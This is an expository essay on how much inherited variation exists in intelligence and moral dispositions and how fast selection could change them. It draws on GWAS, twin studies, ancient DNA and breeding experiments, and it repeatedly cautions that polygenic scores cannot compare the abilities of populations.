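Parents' genes can affect their children through upbringing. Suppose a mother carries variants that helped her stay in school. She may earn more, live near better schools and help with homework, and her children then benefit even from the variants they didn't inherit. A GWAS that doesn't account for her genotype attributes the whole effect to the children's own variants. Corfield and colleagues found associations between parents' genes and children's test scores, though they caution that the parental part of their estimates also includes the effects of assortative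 mating and ancestry.

Assortative mating makes the effects of genetic variants look larger than they are. If people with more education tend to marry each other, a child who inherits a helpful variant from one parent is more likely than average to inherit other helpful variants from the other parent, and part of the effect of those variants is attributed to the first. When this pattern has gone on for many generations, the apparent effect is $\delta/(1-r)$, where $\delta$ is the true effect and $r$ is the correlation between the parents' inherited values. With $r$ at 0.2, every effect looks 25% larger than it is. Such mating can also link unrelated traits. In an ordinary GWAS, Tan and colleagues found a genetic correlation of −0.29 between schooling and body mass index, which would suggest that some of the same genes increase schooling and lower body mass index. When they used only direct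 effects, the correlation was −0.07 and hard to distinguish from zero.

Ancestry biases estimates of genetic effects when it is correlated with environment. If a variant is more common in a prosperous region, it will seem to promote education. GWAS researchers routinely adjust for broad patterns of ancestry, but Wainschtein and colleagues found that their estimates for schooling and intelligence were still too high until they also adjusted for where in Britain people were born. Tan and colleagues think this correlation between ancestry and environment is the main source of confounding in most of the traits they studied. In their data, about 48% of the genome-wide variation in estimated effects on schooling was unrelated to direct effects, compared with 11% for height.

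The best-known genetic score for schooling comes from a 2022 GWAS of about three million people by Aysu Okbay and colleagues. It predicts 12% to 16% of the variation in schooling among people of European ancestry. Controlling for the parents' scores roughly halved the association. The variation a score explains is proportional to the square of its association, so direct effects, which are what matter to parents choosing between embryos, account for only about a quarter of the predictive power, or 3% to 4% of the variation in schooling.

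Tan and colleagues also built a score from direct effects only. It explained just 1.8% of the variation, compared with 5.3% for a score they built in the ordinary way, though it lost little of that power within families. Family data give less precise estimates because they use only the differences between the genetic variants parents could have passed on and the ones they did. Judging by the heritability results, intelligence scores should suffer less from confounding than schooling scores. Van den Berg and colleagues found that the direct predictive power of intelligence scores increased as the GWAS got larger.

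### Why scores can't rank populations

We can't use this evidence to compare the abilities of populations. Differences in average polygenic score between populations can't be interpreted as differences in ability, and larger studies of the same kind wouldn't change that.

Weights estimated for genetic markers in Europeans are less accurate in other populations. A marker that is usually inherited with a causal variant in Europeans may not be inherited with it elsewhere. Researchers also choose which markers to study partly because they vary among Europeans, so they miss variants that are common only in other populations. Confounding also differs between places. Tan and colleagues found that in a large Chinese sample, direct effects explained more of the variation in schooling and height than ordinary associations did, the reverse of the European result.

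Even perfect scores wouldn't be enough, because populations' environments can differ greatly, and a variant's effect can depend on the environment and on a person's other genes. Rosenberg and colleagues point out that the population with the higher genetic propensity can even have the lower average outcome. They also work out that, if selection hasn't pushed the populations apart, the genetic difference in a trait should be about as large as the difference at a typical place in the genome, which is small compared with the variation inside each population. The same cautions apply to scores calculated from ancient DNA.

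### A model that allows an IQ above 1,000

The largest claims about how far existing genetic variation could raise intelligence come from simple arithmetic. In 2014 the physicist Stephen Hsu argued that intelligence depends on roughly 10,000 genetic variants, and that a person with the better version of every one might be about 100 standard deviations above average, which would be an IQ of more than 1,000.

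The calculation is short. Suppose that $N$ variants affect intelligence, that each copy of the better version adds the same amount $a$, and that half of all copies in the population are the better version. Everyone has two copies at each place, so:

1. The average person carries $N$ better copies out of a possible $2N$. The best possible genotype has $N$ more, which puts it $Na$ above the average.
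2. Each place in the genome contributes $a^2/2$ to the variance. If the places are independent, the total variance is $Na^2/2$, and the genetic SD is $a\sqrt{N/2}$.
3. Dividing the distance by the SD gives

$$\frac{Na}{a\sqrt{N/2}} = \sqrt{2N}$$

If 100 genetic variants affect cognitive ability, the best possible genotype is 14 genetic standard deviations above the average. If 10,000 variants affect it, the best genotype is 141 above. At a heritability of 0.5, one genetic standard deviation equals 10.6 IQ points, so a person with the best genotype in the 10,000-variant case would have an IQ of about 1,600.

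More variants mean more headroom because chance averages out across them. With 10,000 variants, the average person has 10,000 better copies, with an SD of only 71. Someone three genetic SDs above the average has about 10,212, only about 2% more. A child of average parents could in principle inherit all 20,000, but the chance is less than one in $10^{6000}$.

The answer depends heavily on how common the better versions already are. If their frequency is $p$ instead of one half, the distance becomes

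$$\sqrt{\frac{2N(1-p)}{p}}$$

When 90% of copies are already the better version, 10,000 variants give 47 SDs instead of 141. When 99.9% are, they give only 4.5. The lower figures matter because many rare variants are probably harmful mutations that most people don't carry. Van den Berg and colleagues found 26 genes in which rare damaging variants lower test scores, typically by a quarter of an SD to a full SD. Repairing those genes would help only the few people who carry the damage. Rare variants outside genes may be less consistently harmful, and there may be far more than 10,000 of them, so the true figure could still be large. But nobody knows their frequencies and effects well enough to calculate it.

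### Why the calculation isn't a forecast

The formula's result should be taken no more literally for intelligence than for height. Whole-genome data put the heritability of height at 0.71, and the SD among men is about 7 cm, so a genetic SD is about 6 cm. If 10,000 equal variants affect height, the formula makes the tallest possible man more than eight metres taller than average. His bones would break under his own weight, and his heart couldn't supply his brain with blood.

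The additive model works well for the people geneticists have studied, nearly all of whom are within a few standard deviations of the average. From these people we can estimate how each variant behaves among ordinary combinations of other variants, but not what would happen if thousands of them changed together. For example, a variant that speeds up the growth of brain cells may help most people but harm someone who already has a hundred others like it.

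Side effects build up too. Of the variants that Wainschtein and colleagues linked to any of their 34 traits, about 8% affected at least two, and one affected 14. The true proportion must be higher, because the study could detect only the stronger effects. In the equal-effects model, pushing intelligence to its limit shifts any other trait by $\sqrt{2N}$ times the genetic correlation between them. The estimated correlation between schooling and body mass index is −0.07, which most researchers would call negligible. If it were real and applied to intelligence, 141 SDs of improvement would lower body mass index by almost ten genetic SDs, enough to reduce an average person's weight to about zero. A careful breeder could avoid the variants with the worst side effects, but each one avoided would reduce the possible gain in intelligence.

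IQ scores stop being meaningful long before 1,600. An IQ score is a rank, not a direct measurement like height in centimetres. Test makers give the test to a few thousand people, put them in order and assign points so that the scores follow a bell curve. An IQ of 190 means a rank of about one in a billion, which about eight people alive could hold. An IQ of 205 means one in roughly 780 billion, several times the number of people who have ever lived, so scores above that don't refer to anything. Hsu conceded that scores in the range he described might have no meaning, but he thought that a person in that range would far surpass anyone in history.

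The weakness is also in the data. A 13-question test can't tell a very able person from an extraordinary one, because both answer everything correctly. The variants researchers have found separate people who get six questions right from people who get seven. It's not known whether the same variants separate good mathematicians from great ones, and it's much more doubtful that they would produce minds more able than any so far.

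The case for a smaller increase depends much less on the model being accurate. In the equal-effects version, someone five genetic SDs above average has about 10,354 better copies out of 20,000, compared with the usual 10,000. At a heritability of 0.5, that gives an IQ of about 153, which some living people already have, though usually thanks in part to luck in their upbringing. Ten genetic SDs would take about 10,707 better copies and give a nominal IQ of 206, just above the top of the scale. In both cases, nearly half of the person's copies would still be the worse versions, so their genome would be far from the theoretical best. Existing variation therefore makes it plausible that people could be born with abilities at or somewhat beyond the top of the present range.

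## How much inherited variation there is in moral dispositions

Psychologists broadly agree on what it means to do better on an IQ test, but there's no such agreement about being a better person. Someone who hopes that evolution will make people more humane could have any of four things in mind:

- dispositions, such as empathy, agreeableness and aggression
- behaviour, such as giving, cooperating and committing crimes
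- judgements and beliefs, such as the belief that slavery is wrong
- the ability to reason well about moral questions

People often have some of these without the others. Thomas Jefferson wrote that slavery was wrong but owned more than 600 slaves over his lifetime. Selection could change any of the four to the extent that people differ in it for genetic reasons, but researchers have measured dispositions much more thoroughly than the other three.

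### Empathy and agreeableness

Most personality research uses five broad traits, known as the Big Five: extraversion, agreeableness, conscientiousness, neuroticism and openness to experience. Agreeableness comes closest to kindness, since it covers compassion, respectfulness and trust. Researchers usually measure it by asking people to describe themselves. *Personality Genomics* (Schwaba, Nivard and colleagues, 2025) reports that twin and family studies typically find that genetic differences account for 30% to 60% of the variation in personality traits. *Increasing homozygosity is associated with a less open personality* cites a meta-analysis of more than 100,000 people that estimated about 40%, with higher estimates from studies of twins than from studies of families or adoptees.

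Studies of more obviously moral traits give similar results. *Genetic and environmental contributions to prosocial behaviour*, a study of South Korean twins aged two to nine, cites earlier findings that about half of the variation among adults in altruism, empathy and social responsibility is genetic. *Genetic and environmental influences on structure of the social brain in childhood* gives estimates of 60% to 69% for seven-year-olds, from studies in which parents rated their children. Knafo-Noam, Uzefovsky and colleagues (2015), in *The prosocial personality and its facets*, asked the mothers of 183 pairs of Israeli twins about their children's sharing, helping, kindness, social concern and empathic concern. The five ratings were positively correlated, so mothers, at least, see some children as kinder in general.

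Twin studies also find that growing up in the same home makes people hardly any more alike in personality. Upbringing may still have an effect. Parents may affect each of their children differently, and comparing ordinary homes within one society can't show how a very different culture would affect personality.

Selection probably couldn't use all of the heritability that twin studies find. Schwaba and colleagues note that identical twins tend to be more than twice as alike in personality as fraternal twins. Additive genetic effects alone couldn't produce so large a difference. The excess may come from combinations of variants, which parents don't reliably pass on, or from the way twins answer questionnaires. However, measurement error lowers heritability estimates, and studies that combine ratings from several people find higher heritability.

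A reasonable guess for the additive heritability of agreeableness is 0.2 to 0.4. The genetic standard deviation would then be 0.45 to 0.63 of the trait's total standard deviation, compared with 0.71 for intelligence if its heritability is 0.5. Selection would therefore have somewhat less genetic variation to act on than it has for intelligence, but still a good deal.

### Games and crime

Genes explain less of what people do on a single occasion. In the trust game, one player decides how much money to send to a stranger, the experimenter multiplies it, and the stranger decides how much to send back. *Oxytocin and Vasopressin Receptor Gene Polymorphisms* describes two twin studies of this game by David Cesarini and colleagues. Identical twins' decisions about how much to send correlated at 0.13 in the United States and 0.25 in Sweden, compared with 0.07 and 0.01 for fraternal twins. The estimated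 heritability of trust was 10% in the American study (confidence interval 4% to 21%) and 20% in the Swedish one (3% to 38%). *Genetic and environmental influences on structure of the social brain in childhood* mentions an experiment that let children aged seven to nine compensate someone else and found no significant influence of either genes or shared upbringing.

One choice in a game is a very noisy measure of how generous someone is. If any two of a person's choices correlate at $r$, the average of $k$ choices has a reliability of

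$$\frac{kr}{1+(k-1)r}$$

When $r$ is 0.2, a single choice has a reliability of 0.2, but the average of 20 choices has a reliability of 0.83. Parents have watched their children make thousands of choices, so their ratings may reflect a real tendency that is hard to detect in a single game. But the same parent usually rates both twins, and may describe identical twins as more alike than they are. The heritability of generosity across many situations is probably somewhere between the 10% estimated from games and the 69% estimated from parents' ratings.

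Antisocial behaviour looks about as heritable as kindness. *Genetic and environmental contributions to prosocial behaviour* counts more than 50 twin and adoption studies that put the genetic share of variation in antisocial behaviour at around half. The share may be higher when the behaviour comes with callousness, a lack of feeling for others that is characteristic of psychopaths. In 2005, Essi Viding and colleagues estimated from teachers' ratings of 3,687 pairs of seven-year-old twins that extreme callousness was 67% heritable. Antisocial behaviour was 81% heritable among highly callous children, compared with 30% among the others.

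Researchers have had little success in finding the genetic variants responsible. Tielbeek, Medland and colleagues (2012), in *Unraveling the Genetic Etiology of Adult Antisocial Behavior*, searched the genomes of 4,816 people and found no variants that met the usual standard of evidence. Larger collaborations followed, but even a combined sample of 31,968 produced no robust results, according to *Exploring the Genomic Architectures of Health, Physical Traits and Antisocial Behavioral Outcomes*. *Genome-wide association study of antisocial personality disorder diagnostic criteria* found one variant in a sample of 3,217 alcohol-dependent people. This could easily be a false positive, since nearly all the early reports of genes for personality came from small samples and failed to replicate.

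Studies of "externalizing", a broader category of behaviour that involves poor self-control, have done better. A large GWAS linked 579 variants to it. Schwaba and colleagues report that a polygenic score from that study predicted who in a separate American sample would be arrested, use illegal drugs or lose a job. These results depend on law and policing as well as character, because the same impulsiveness might lead to prison in one country and a fine in another. Many of the variants are also associated with being adventurous, so selecting against crime might produce a more timid population.

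### Beliefs and moral reasoning

People could inherit a tendency to find some moral ideas more compelling than others, even though nobody inherits the belief that slavery is wrong. Moral foundations theory, which the psychologist Jonathan Haidt helped develop, holds that genes supply a "first draft" of the moral mind and that culture revises it, as *Moral Foundations Predict Religious Orientations in New Zealand* explains. The foundations include care and fairness, which concern the treatment of individuals, and loyalty, authority and sanctity, which concern what people owe to their groups.

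Evidence conflicts on whether these concerns are heritable. In 2017, Kevin Smith and colleagues found little sign that they are, and people's answers changed a good deal over time. In 2022, Michael Zakharin and Timothy Bates combined two samples of twins, totaling 2,020 people, and estimated a heritability of 49% for concerns about individuals and 66% for concerns about the group.

The questionnaire is part of the trouble. *Remapping the foundations of morality* (Zakharin and Bates, 2021) found that the five foundations fitted people's answers poorly, and that loyalty to clan and loyalty to country needed separate scales. In *Age, gender, and score distributions of moral foundations* (Zakharin and Bates, 2026), which covers about 2,500 British and American adults, scores for care cluster near the top of the scale, so it can't distinguish an ordinarily caring person from an exceptionally caring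 one. The group concerns were about 0.75 SD stronger in the oldest people than in the youngest. This may be an effect of ageing, but if it's a difference between generations, culture has moved moral opinion within one lifetime by more than the genetic SD of many traits.

The Defining Issues Test measures moral reasoning by presenting a dilemma, such as whether to steal a drug for a dying wife, and asking people to rank considerations by importance. It gives more credit for general principles than for self-interest or obedience to rules, so the scores depend on the test makers' view of which reasons are good. People with more education tend to score higher. General reasoning ability is partly heritable, so moral reasoning ability probably is too, but geneticists have studied moral reasoning far less.

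### Predicting kindness from DNA

The largest genetic study of personality so far appeared in *Nature* in September 2026. Nature Asia's *Genetic variants associated with human personality* (2026) reports that the study found more than 1,000 variants linked to the Big Five personality traits in over a million people, though only the neuroticism data cover that many. Live Science's *1 million people's genes reveal the heritability of the Big Five* gives about 600,000 for agreeableness and the other three traits. QIMR Berghofer's *Genes linked to personality traits may influence our health*, a statement from one of the participating institutes, says each variant has only a very small effect.

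Common variants account for about 10% of the variation in a typical personality trait, according to Schwaba and colleagues, compared with 16% to 23% for intelligence. Polygenic scores capture only part of that. *A genome-wide investigation into the underlying genetic architecture of personality traits*, an earlier GWAS of up to 682,688 people, tested its scores on a separate group of 4,532 and found that they explained 3% of the variation in agreeableness and 1% in conscientiousness. Someone two standard deviations above average on a score that explains 3% would be expected to be about a third of a standard deviation more agreeable than average.

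The best score for schooling appears to predict far better, but its direct effects explain only 3% to 4% of the variation. Personality scores lose much less of their predictive power within families. Schwaba and colleagues report that they predict personality differences between siblings about as well as differences between strangers. Assortative mating inflates the estimates less because people hardly choose partners for their personality, and the family home adds little. For someone choosing between siblings, a score for agreeableness may already be almost as informative as one for schooling. This comparison is rough because it combines different studies, and family results match ordinary results slightly less well for agreeableness than for most of the Big Five. The match is also weaker for externalizing.

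The genetic variants linked to agreeableness also seem to have less consistent effects across groups than those linked to the other Big Five traits. Researchers measure this consistency with a genetic correlation, which is 1 when the effects match perfectly. Across regions, questionnaires and age groups, the average was 0.72 for agreeableness and 0.90 for the other traits. Schwaba and colleagues suggest that cultures may differ in what they regard as disagreeable. If some variants made people sarcastic, for example, and Americans minded sarcasm more than the British did, those variants would lower agreeableness more in America than in Britain. Breeders who selected for agreeableness might therefore be selecting partly for what one country considers good manners.

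### Which direction would be more humane

Even if selection could easily change these traits, somebody would have to judge which way to change them. Few people would probably, on reflection, endorse the highest possible score on any one questionnaire as the goal.

Empathy can make people crueller to outsiders. For example, a man who feels intensely for his wounded neighbours may be the most eager to bomb the village their attackers came from. The philosophers Buchanan and Powell point out in *The Evolution of Moral Progress* that the hormone oxytocin can increase generosity and trust, but tends to lose these effects when a rival group is involved. If altruism evolved because it helped groups fight each other, the same biology may produce both kindness to insiders and hostility to outsiders, so strengthening one might strengthen the other.

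Persson and Savulescu (2019), in *The evolution of moral progress and biomedical moral enhancement*, reply that altruism may have needed conflict to evolve but not to continue. They also think people can choose to imagine what a stranger feels, and that reasoning can remove prejudices that stop them from doing so. That's plausible, but it means greater empathy would have to come with good reasoning, as they accept.

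Agreeable people may find it hard to refuse an order. In 2015, Laurent Bègue and colleagues reported on 66 people who had taken part in a version of Stanley Milgram's obedience experiment, disguised as a French television game show. The host told them to give another contestant what they believed were painful electric shocks. The more agreeable participants were willing to give stronger shocks. The sample was small, but the result makes sense, because the host stood in front of them and the victim was out of sight.

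Whether guilt makes people behave better depends on their moral beliefs. In Mark Twain's novel, Huckleberry Finn helps Jim escape from slavery and feels guilty, because everyone he knows would call it stealing from Jim's owner. He protects Jim anyway and concludes that he must be wicked. If Huck had been more prone to guilt, he would have turned Jim in.

Loyalty and a sense of justice are just as ambiguous. *Do Binding Moral Foundations Predict a Hypothetical Moral Behavior?* associates loyalty with self-sacrifice, but also with anger at people who deviate from the group. *Justice sensitivity is undergirded by separate heritable motivations* uses twins to separate a principled concern about injustice from an opportunistic concern, which people feel mainly when they are the victims. Both are heritable, so selecting for people who complain most about injustice could easily increase the opportunistic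 concern instead of the principled one.

It's easier to agree on which traits to reduce than on which to increase. *Moral Enhancement* (Douglas, 2008) defines a moral enhancement as a change that can be expected to leave someone with morally better motives. Its examples are weakening a strong aversion to certain racial groups and weakening impulses to violence. Hardly anyone would, on reflection, want to be more callous than they are, so a population with fewer extremely callous people would almost certainly be an improvement. It's much less clear that making ordinary people more empathetic or agreeable would be. Most people would probably endorse a combination of concern for others, including strangers, with independence and good judgement. No standard questionnaire measures that combination, and a GWAS can only find genetic variants associated with traits that have been measured.

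### Moral change without genetic change

Attitudes to slavery have changed far too quickly for selection to be the cause. Slavery was legal in much of the world in the early nineteenth century, and every country has abolished it in the roughly seven generations since. Suppose, with invented figures, that 90% of people tolerated slavery then and 1% do now. If attitudes follow a bell curve, the average has moved by about 3.6 SDs, or half an SD per generation. With a heritability of 0.4, the formula $R = h^2 S$ implies that parents would have to be 1.3 SDs more opposed to slavery than the average for their generation. That would require roughly the most opposed quarter of people to be the only ones who had children, and no selection close to that strong took place.

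Concern for foreigners and animals has also spread within a few centuries, through the human rights movement and laws against cruelty. Buchanan and Powell explain such changes by treating the exclusion of outsiders as a conditional response, like the armour that certain water fleas grow only if they detect a predator's chemical traces while developing. In their account, people respond to signs of danger from outsiders, such as infectious disease, scarcity and what their culture teaches them about other groups. These signs became less common as states reduced violence and markets rewarded trade with strangers, so moral concern could expand.

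On this theory, a disposition can evolve and still depend heavily on circumstances, so institutions can do a great deal without any change in genes. Buchanan and Powell note that developed democracies almost never go to war with each other, although scholars dispute why. They also argue that much American opposition to action on climate change comes from false beliefs about the evidence and distrust of scientists, which no drug or gene could correct.

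Their theory also suggests that a kinder population might not stay kind. Descendants with a weaker inherited tendency to exclude outsiders might still turn on them in a famine or an epidemic, and people with present-day genes might treat strangers better in a safe, prosperous society. If so, anyone who wants humane people to build AI has reason to care about the society those people live in as well as their genes.

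### Limits that everyone shares

Some thinkers conclude from evolution that norms of universal concern are futile or unsuited to human beings. According to *Moral progress*, a survey of the debate, this challenge has dominated recent discussion of whether moral progress can last. Persson and Savulescu don't go that far. They want people to become more altruistic but doubt that culture alone can achieve this, and they favour research into drugs, brain stimulation and genetic changes that might help.

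Persson and Savulescu (2017) argue in *Moral Hard‐Wiring and Moral Enhancement* that a response to threats explains only part of human partiality. Parents favour their own children, but not because other people's children threaten them. People also care more about friends than strangers, more about one identifiable victim than about many who appear only in statistics, and more about next year than the next century. Persson and Savulescu trace these limits to a morality that evolved to help small groups cooperate. Removing hostility to outsiders may therefore lead people to trade with them without caring about them for their own sake.

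Persson and Savulescu distinguish what societies officially believe from what people are prepared to do. A European Union treaty recognises animals as sentient and requires member states to pay "full regard" to their welfare, but people in the EU still breed and kill billions of them for food. Few rich countries have met the United Nations target of giving 0.7% of GDP in aid. In their later paper, they add that people can still learn about morality from the Buddha or Socrates, although the physics of that time is long out of date. They take this as a sign that human nature has changed little in 2,500 years.

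The aid example isn't conclusive, because some people oppose aid because they think it doesn't work. But the general distinction is sound, and it means both sides can be partly right. Culture has changed what people condemn, sometimes very quickly, but it has probably had less effect on how much they would give up for a stranger.

This diagnosis raises a problem for the evolutionary argument, because selection can't use existing variation to remove a limit that everyone shares. Genes are the reason people have ten fingers, for instance, but the heritability of finger number is low because most people who have fewer lost them in accidents. If everyone favoured their own children to the same degree, the heritability of that bias would be zero, and selection couldn't change it until new mutations arose.

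People seem to vary in how far their concern extends. Persson and Savulescu mention psychopaths, who barely respond to even the most vivid suffering, and the Buddhist monk Matthieu Ricard, who has spent decades training his compassion through meditation. Some of Ricard's altruism may be inherited, but much of it could be due to the training. The twin studies don't show how much of this variation is genetic, because their questions about sharing, helping and compassion mostly concern people one meets. Someone could score at the top of all these scales and still care very little about people on another continent or people who will be born in a thousand years.

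## How far and how fast selection could move a population

Inherited variation limits what selection could do, but its pace depends on how many more children people have when they have more of a trait. Nobody can observe thousands of years of future selection, so the best available evidence comes from a simple formula, ancient DNA, experiments on plants and animals, and fossil skulls. These sources give very different estimates of the speed.

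### The breeder's equation

Geneticists call $R = h^2 S$ the breeder's equation, and it follows from how parents pass on genetic variants. Suppose a mother and father both have an IQ of 115, 15 points above average. Part of their advantage comes from their genes and the rest from upbringing, luck and errors in the test. If heritability is 0.5, about 7.5 of the 15 points are genetic on average. Each parent passes on a random half of their variants, so the children inherit the average of the parents' genetic advantages but not the rest, and we should expect them to score about 107.5. Applying the same reasoning to a whole generation of parents gives the formula.

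No breeder picks the parents in natural selection, but $S$ still differs from zero if people with more of a trait have more children. Divide a population at its average IQ. On a bell curve, people in the upper half are 0.8 SD above the average and people in the lower half are 0.8 SD below it, taking each half as a whole. If the upper half have 2.25 children each and the lower half have 1.75, and we count each parent once per child, then

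$$S = \frac{2.25 \times 0.8 - 1.75 \times 0.8}{2.25 + 1.75} = 0.1 \text{ SD}$$

With a heritability of 0.5, the next generation's average is 0.05 SD higher, or 0.75 IQ points. If nothing changed for 5,000 years (about 180 generations), the average would rise by 9 SDs to a nominal IQ of 235, which is well beyond the range where IQ scores are meaningful.

In theory, existing genetic variation could supply such a rise. If 10,000 variants with equal effects influence intelligence, the versions that raise it would only have to go from 50% of all copies to about 54.5%. If there were only 100 variants, the same rise would bring the population close to the maximum of $\sqrt{2N}$ genetic SDs, where $N$ is the number of variants.

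The assumption that nothing would change is much harder to believe. The abler half would have to keep having half a child more than the others for 5,000 years, despite changes in religion, farming, disease and government. Heritability would have to stay at 0.5, and the variants would have to keep having the same effects in people unlike anyone they have been measured in. The formula is reliable for one generation and reasonably good for ten or twenty, but over longer periods it's better to look at how populations have actually changed.

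### Ten thousand years of ancient DNA

*Ancient DNA reveals pervasive directional selection across West Eurasia* (Akbari, Perry and colleagues, 2026) is the largest study of past human selection. It used DNA from 15,836 people who lived in Europe and the Near East over the past 18,000 years, 10,016 of them newly sequenced, and from 6,438 modern people.

Migration makes such data hard to interpret. If farmers move into a region and carry a certain variant more often than the hunters who lived there, the variant becomes more common without any selection. So Akbari and colleagues measured how closely each person was related to every other, and tested whether the date when someone lived helped to predict their variants once relatedness was taken into account. For each variant, they fitted the equation

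$$\ln\frac{p_i}{1-p_i} = \alpha + s\,t_i + g_i$$

Here $p_i$ is the variant's frequency in person $i$'s population, $\alpha$ is a constant, $t_i$ is the date in units of two generations, and $g_i$ is the part that relatedness and chance explain. The selection coefficient $s$ measures the advantage of carrying the variant. If $s$ is clearly different from zero, the variant's frequency moved in the same direction in many places at once, which migration is unlikely to cause.

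Akbari and colleagues found 479 places in the genome where they put the probability of selection above 99%. No earlier study of this kind had found more than 21. The median strength of selection was 0.86%, and a variant with that advantage would rise in frequency from 10% to about a third in ten thousand years. Even so, they attribute only about 2% of all the changes in variant frequency to selection in a consistent direction. Nearly all the rest came from migration, chance and selection that changed direction.

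Then they looked at polygenic scores, using 563 genome-wide association studies of modern people. Some of the clearest changes were these:

| Trait the score predicts today | Change over ten millennia, in SDs of the score |
|---|---|
| Light skin | +1.80 |
| Household income | +1.12 |
| Walking pace | +0.87 |
| Intelligence test results | +0.74 |
| Years of schooling | +0.63 |
| Schizophrenia | −0.74 |
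| Body fat | −1.04 |

The measured result for intelligence is a change of 0.74 SD over ten thousand years, which people often round up to a full SD. At 29 years per generation, that period is about 345 generations, so the measured change is about 0.002 SD per generation, and a full SD would be 0.003.

The pace also varied. David Reich, who leads the Harvard laboratory behind the study, says in Dwarkesh Podcast's *Why the Bronze Age was an inflection point in human evolution* that selection on the intelligence score was strongest between 4,000 and 2,000 years ago, at about two SDs per 10,000 years. He was surprised to see no sign of it in the data for the last 2,000 years, when one might expect cities, writing and trade to have made intelligence more useful.

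### What 0.74 SD means in IQ points

A shift of one SD in a polygenic score moves the median person to what used to be the 85th percentile of that score. The podcast's host took it to mean the 85th percentile of a trait like intelligence, but the score captures only a small part of what people inherit, so a change in the score isn't the same as a change in ability.

Suppose the score explains 5% of the variation in intelligence. If only the variants it captures had changed, a shift of 0.74 SD in the score would raise intelligence by $0.74 \times \sqrt{0.05}$, or 0.17 SD, which is about 2.5 IQ points. But if selection acted on intelligence itself, the variants the score misses should have shifted too. If people's whole inherited ability moved by 0.74 genetic SDs, and a genetic SD is 10.6 IQ points, the gain would be about 8 points. It could be larger, because an imprecise score understates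 the shift in whatever it measures.

Eight points in 345 generations is 0.023 points per generation, over thirty times slower than in the example with 2.25 and 1.75 children. To produce it, people in the upper half would have needed only about 1.5 more children per hundred people than those in the lower half, a difference too small for a village to notice. At that pace, 5,000 years would add about four points. Even at the pace of Reich's fastest period, the same 5,000 years would add only about eleven.

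### Whether intelligence was what selection favoured

Ancient DNA studies have been seriously wrong before. According to *How population stratification led to a decade of sensationally false genetic findings*, a well-known result about the evolution of height, from a paper on which Reich was a corresponding author, was an artifact of ancestry. When Akbari and colleagues looked for a trend in height in the new data without correcting for ancestry, they found one with odds against chance of more than $10^{158}$ to one, but it disappeared after the correction.

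They therefore checked the schooling result in two other ways. First, they recalculated the score using the effects of variants measured in East Asians, whose history couldn't have produced the same errors as European migrations, and the trend remained strong. Then they used direct effects from family studies, which avoid confounding by ancestry. The trend persisted, but chance alone would produce one that strong about two or three times in a hundred. The first check is good evidence that something real happened, but the second is weaker than one would like, since direct effects are the ones that matter for selection.

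It's less clear what selection was acting on, since IQ tests and degrees didn't exist in the Bronze Age. In *Richard Hanania on Race and Intelligence*, a blog post that attacks a commentator's use of the study, Turkheimer (2026) accepts that the scores rose but points out that educational attainment was then "a completely meaningless concept". The variants that raise scores for intelligence, income and schooling overlap heavily with those that lower the risk of type 2 diabetes, so selection against storing fat, for example, could have raised the intelligence score as a side effect. Akbari and colleagues tried to separate the part of schooling that depends on cognitive ability from the part that depends on other traits, such as persistence. Both had risen, and they couldn't tell which had risen more. They found no change in the variants that affect brain volume.

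Reich guesses that selection may have favoured something like planning ahead or putting off rewards, including having children later and investing more in each one. If he's right, the change in the Bronze Age was partly an increase in patience. Most people don't imagine cleverer descendants that way, but patience might still be useful to someone trying to align AI.

The result seems to conflict with another finding, that the variants with the clearest signs of selection were no more likely than others to affect mental traits. Any excess for behavioural traits was too small to confirm, whereas variants that affect the blood and immune system were heavily overrepresented. Akbari and colleagues attribute this to the thousands of variants that affect the brain, each very slightly, so that selection can change their combined effect while barely changing how common any one of them is. The team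 had to remove between 449 and 1,056 regions of the genome before the trends in intelligence, income and schooling lost significance. Their explanation is plausible and fits the breeder's equation. But it also means that the evidence on intelligence rests entirely on adding up small effects, where slight errors matter most.

Other studies agree only in part. *Problems with studying directional natural selection in humans* (Mikhailova, 2023) reviews several earlier ones. One, of 827 ancient genomes, also found that intelligence scores rose in Europe after farming arrived. Another, using modern genomes, suggested that selection on intelligence changed direction about 133 generations (some 3,700 years) ago, in the middle of the period when Reich thinks it was strongest. A third compared ancient and modern Britons over 4,500 years and found evidence of selection for only one of 28 complex traits,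 skin colour. The newer study deserves more weight because it has far more data than any of these, but it covers only one part of the world and assumes for simplicity that selection was constant.

None of this allows comparisons between populations. Reich says the predicted scores of Europe's early hunter-gatherers are about three standard deviations below the modern average, and that scores jumped when farmers moved in. His test is designed to exclude such jumps, and they can't be read as differences in ability, for the same reasons that apply to polygenic scores generally. *Race Realism vs. 15,836 Ancient Genomes* (2026) makes this argument against writers who have cited the study to support racial theories.

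### Selection that changes direction

Extending the trend far into the future would be a mistake, because selection can change direction. One variant of the gene *TYK2* rose from almost 0% to 9% of copies of the gene between 9,000 and 3,000 years ago. People with two copies of this variant are highly vulnerable to tuberculosis, and the variant's share has since fallen to about 3%, presumably because tuberculosis had spread.

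Reversals like this must have been common. Hawks writes in *How human evolution has been speeding up* that he and his colleagues had already found signs of hundreds of helpful variants spreading in the last 40,000 years, in people of European, African and East Asian ancestry. If hundreds of variants had kept spreading for tens of thousands of years at the speeds Akbari and colleagues measured, many would now be universal in one part of the world and absent in another, but hardly any are. Akbari and colleagues conclude that the strength of selection has changed over time, and that farming and denser settlement may have made it unusually intense. There is also some evidence that the schooling trend has since reversed, at least in twentieth-century Iceland.

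### What breeders have achieved

Selection can move a population much faster when people keep selecting in the same direction. In 1896, researchers at the University of Illinois began breeding maize for high oil content. They started with 163 ears, which averaged 4.7% oil, and none had much more than 6%. Each year they planted seed from the oiliest ears. After a hundred generations the average was above 20%, more than 20 genetic standard deviations above where it began. After 48 generations, they began selecting part of the crop for low oil instead, and its oil content fell, so the crop still had genetic variation in oil content at that point.

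A hundred human generations take 2,800 years. The maize shows that selection can move an average far outside the original range in that many generations, even though no ear at the start was near the final level. Selection for high oil also left the plants yielding much less grain than ordinary maize, and no farmer would grow them for food. The low-oil line fell below 1% oil and couldn't go much further because it was already close to zero.

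Selection can change behaviour quickly too. In 1959 the Soviet geneticist Dmitry Belyaev began breeding silver foxes for tameness. His colleagues bred from only about a fifth of the females and a twentieth of the males. Lyudmila Trut, who ran the experiment after him, reported in 1999 that 18% of the tenth generation were in the tamest class, which whimpered for human attention and licked people like dogs. By about the thirtieth generation, the share had risen to between 70% and 80%. Some foxes also had floppy ears, curled tails and patchy coats, which biologists cited for decades as side effects of selection for tameness. Kathryn Lord and colleagues questioned that explanation in 2020, because the foxes came from Canadian fur farms where foxes had long been bred, and photographs show that some foxes there were already spotted and friendly.

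The fox results are encouraging if we hope selection could make people gentler. But the breeders selected for a lack of fear and aggression towards humans at the front of a cage, not for concern about other foxes, let alone distant ones.

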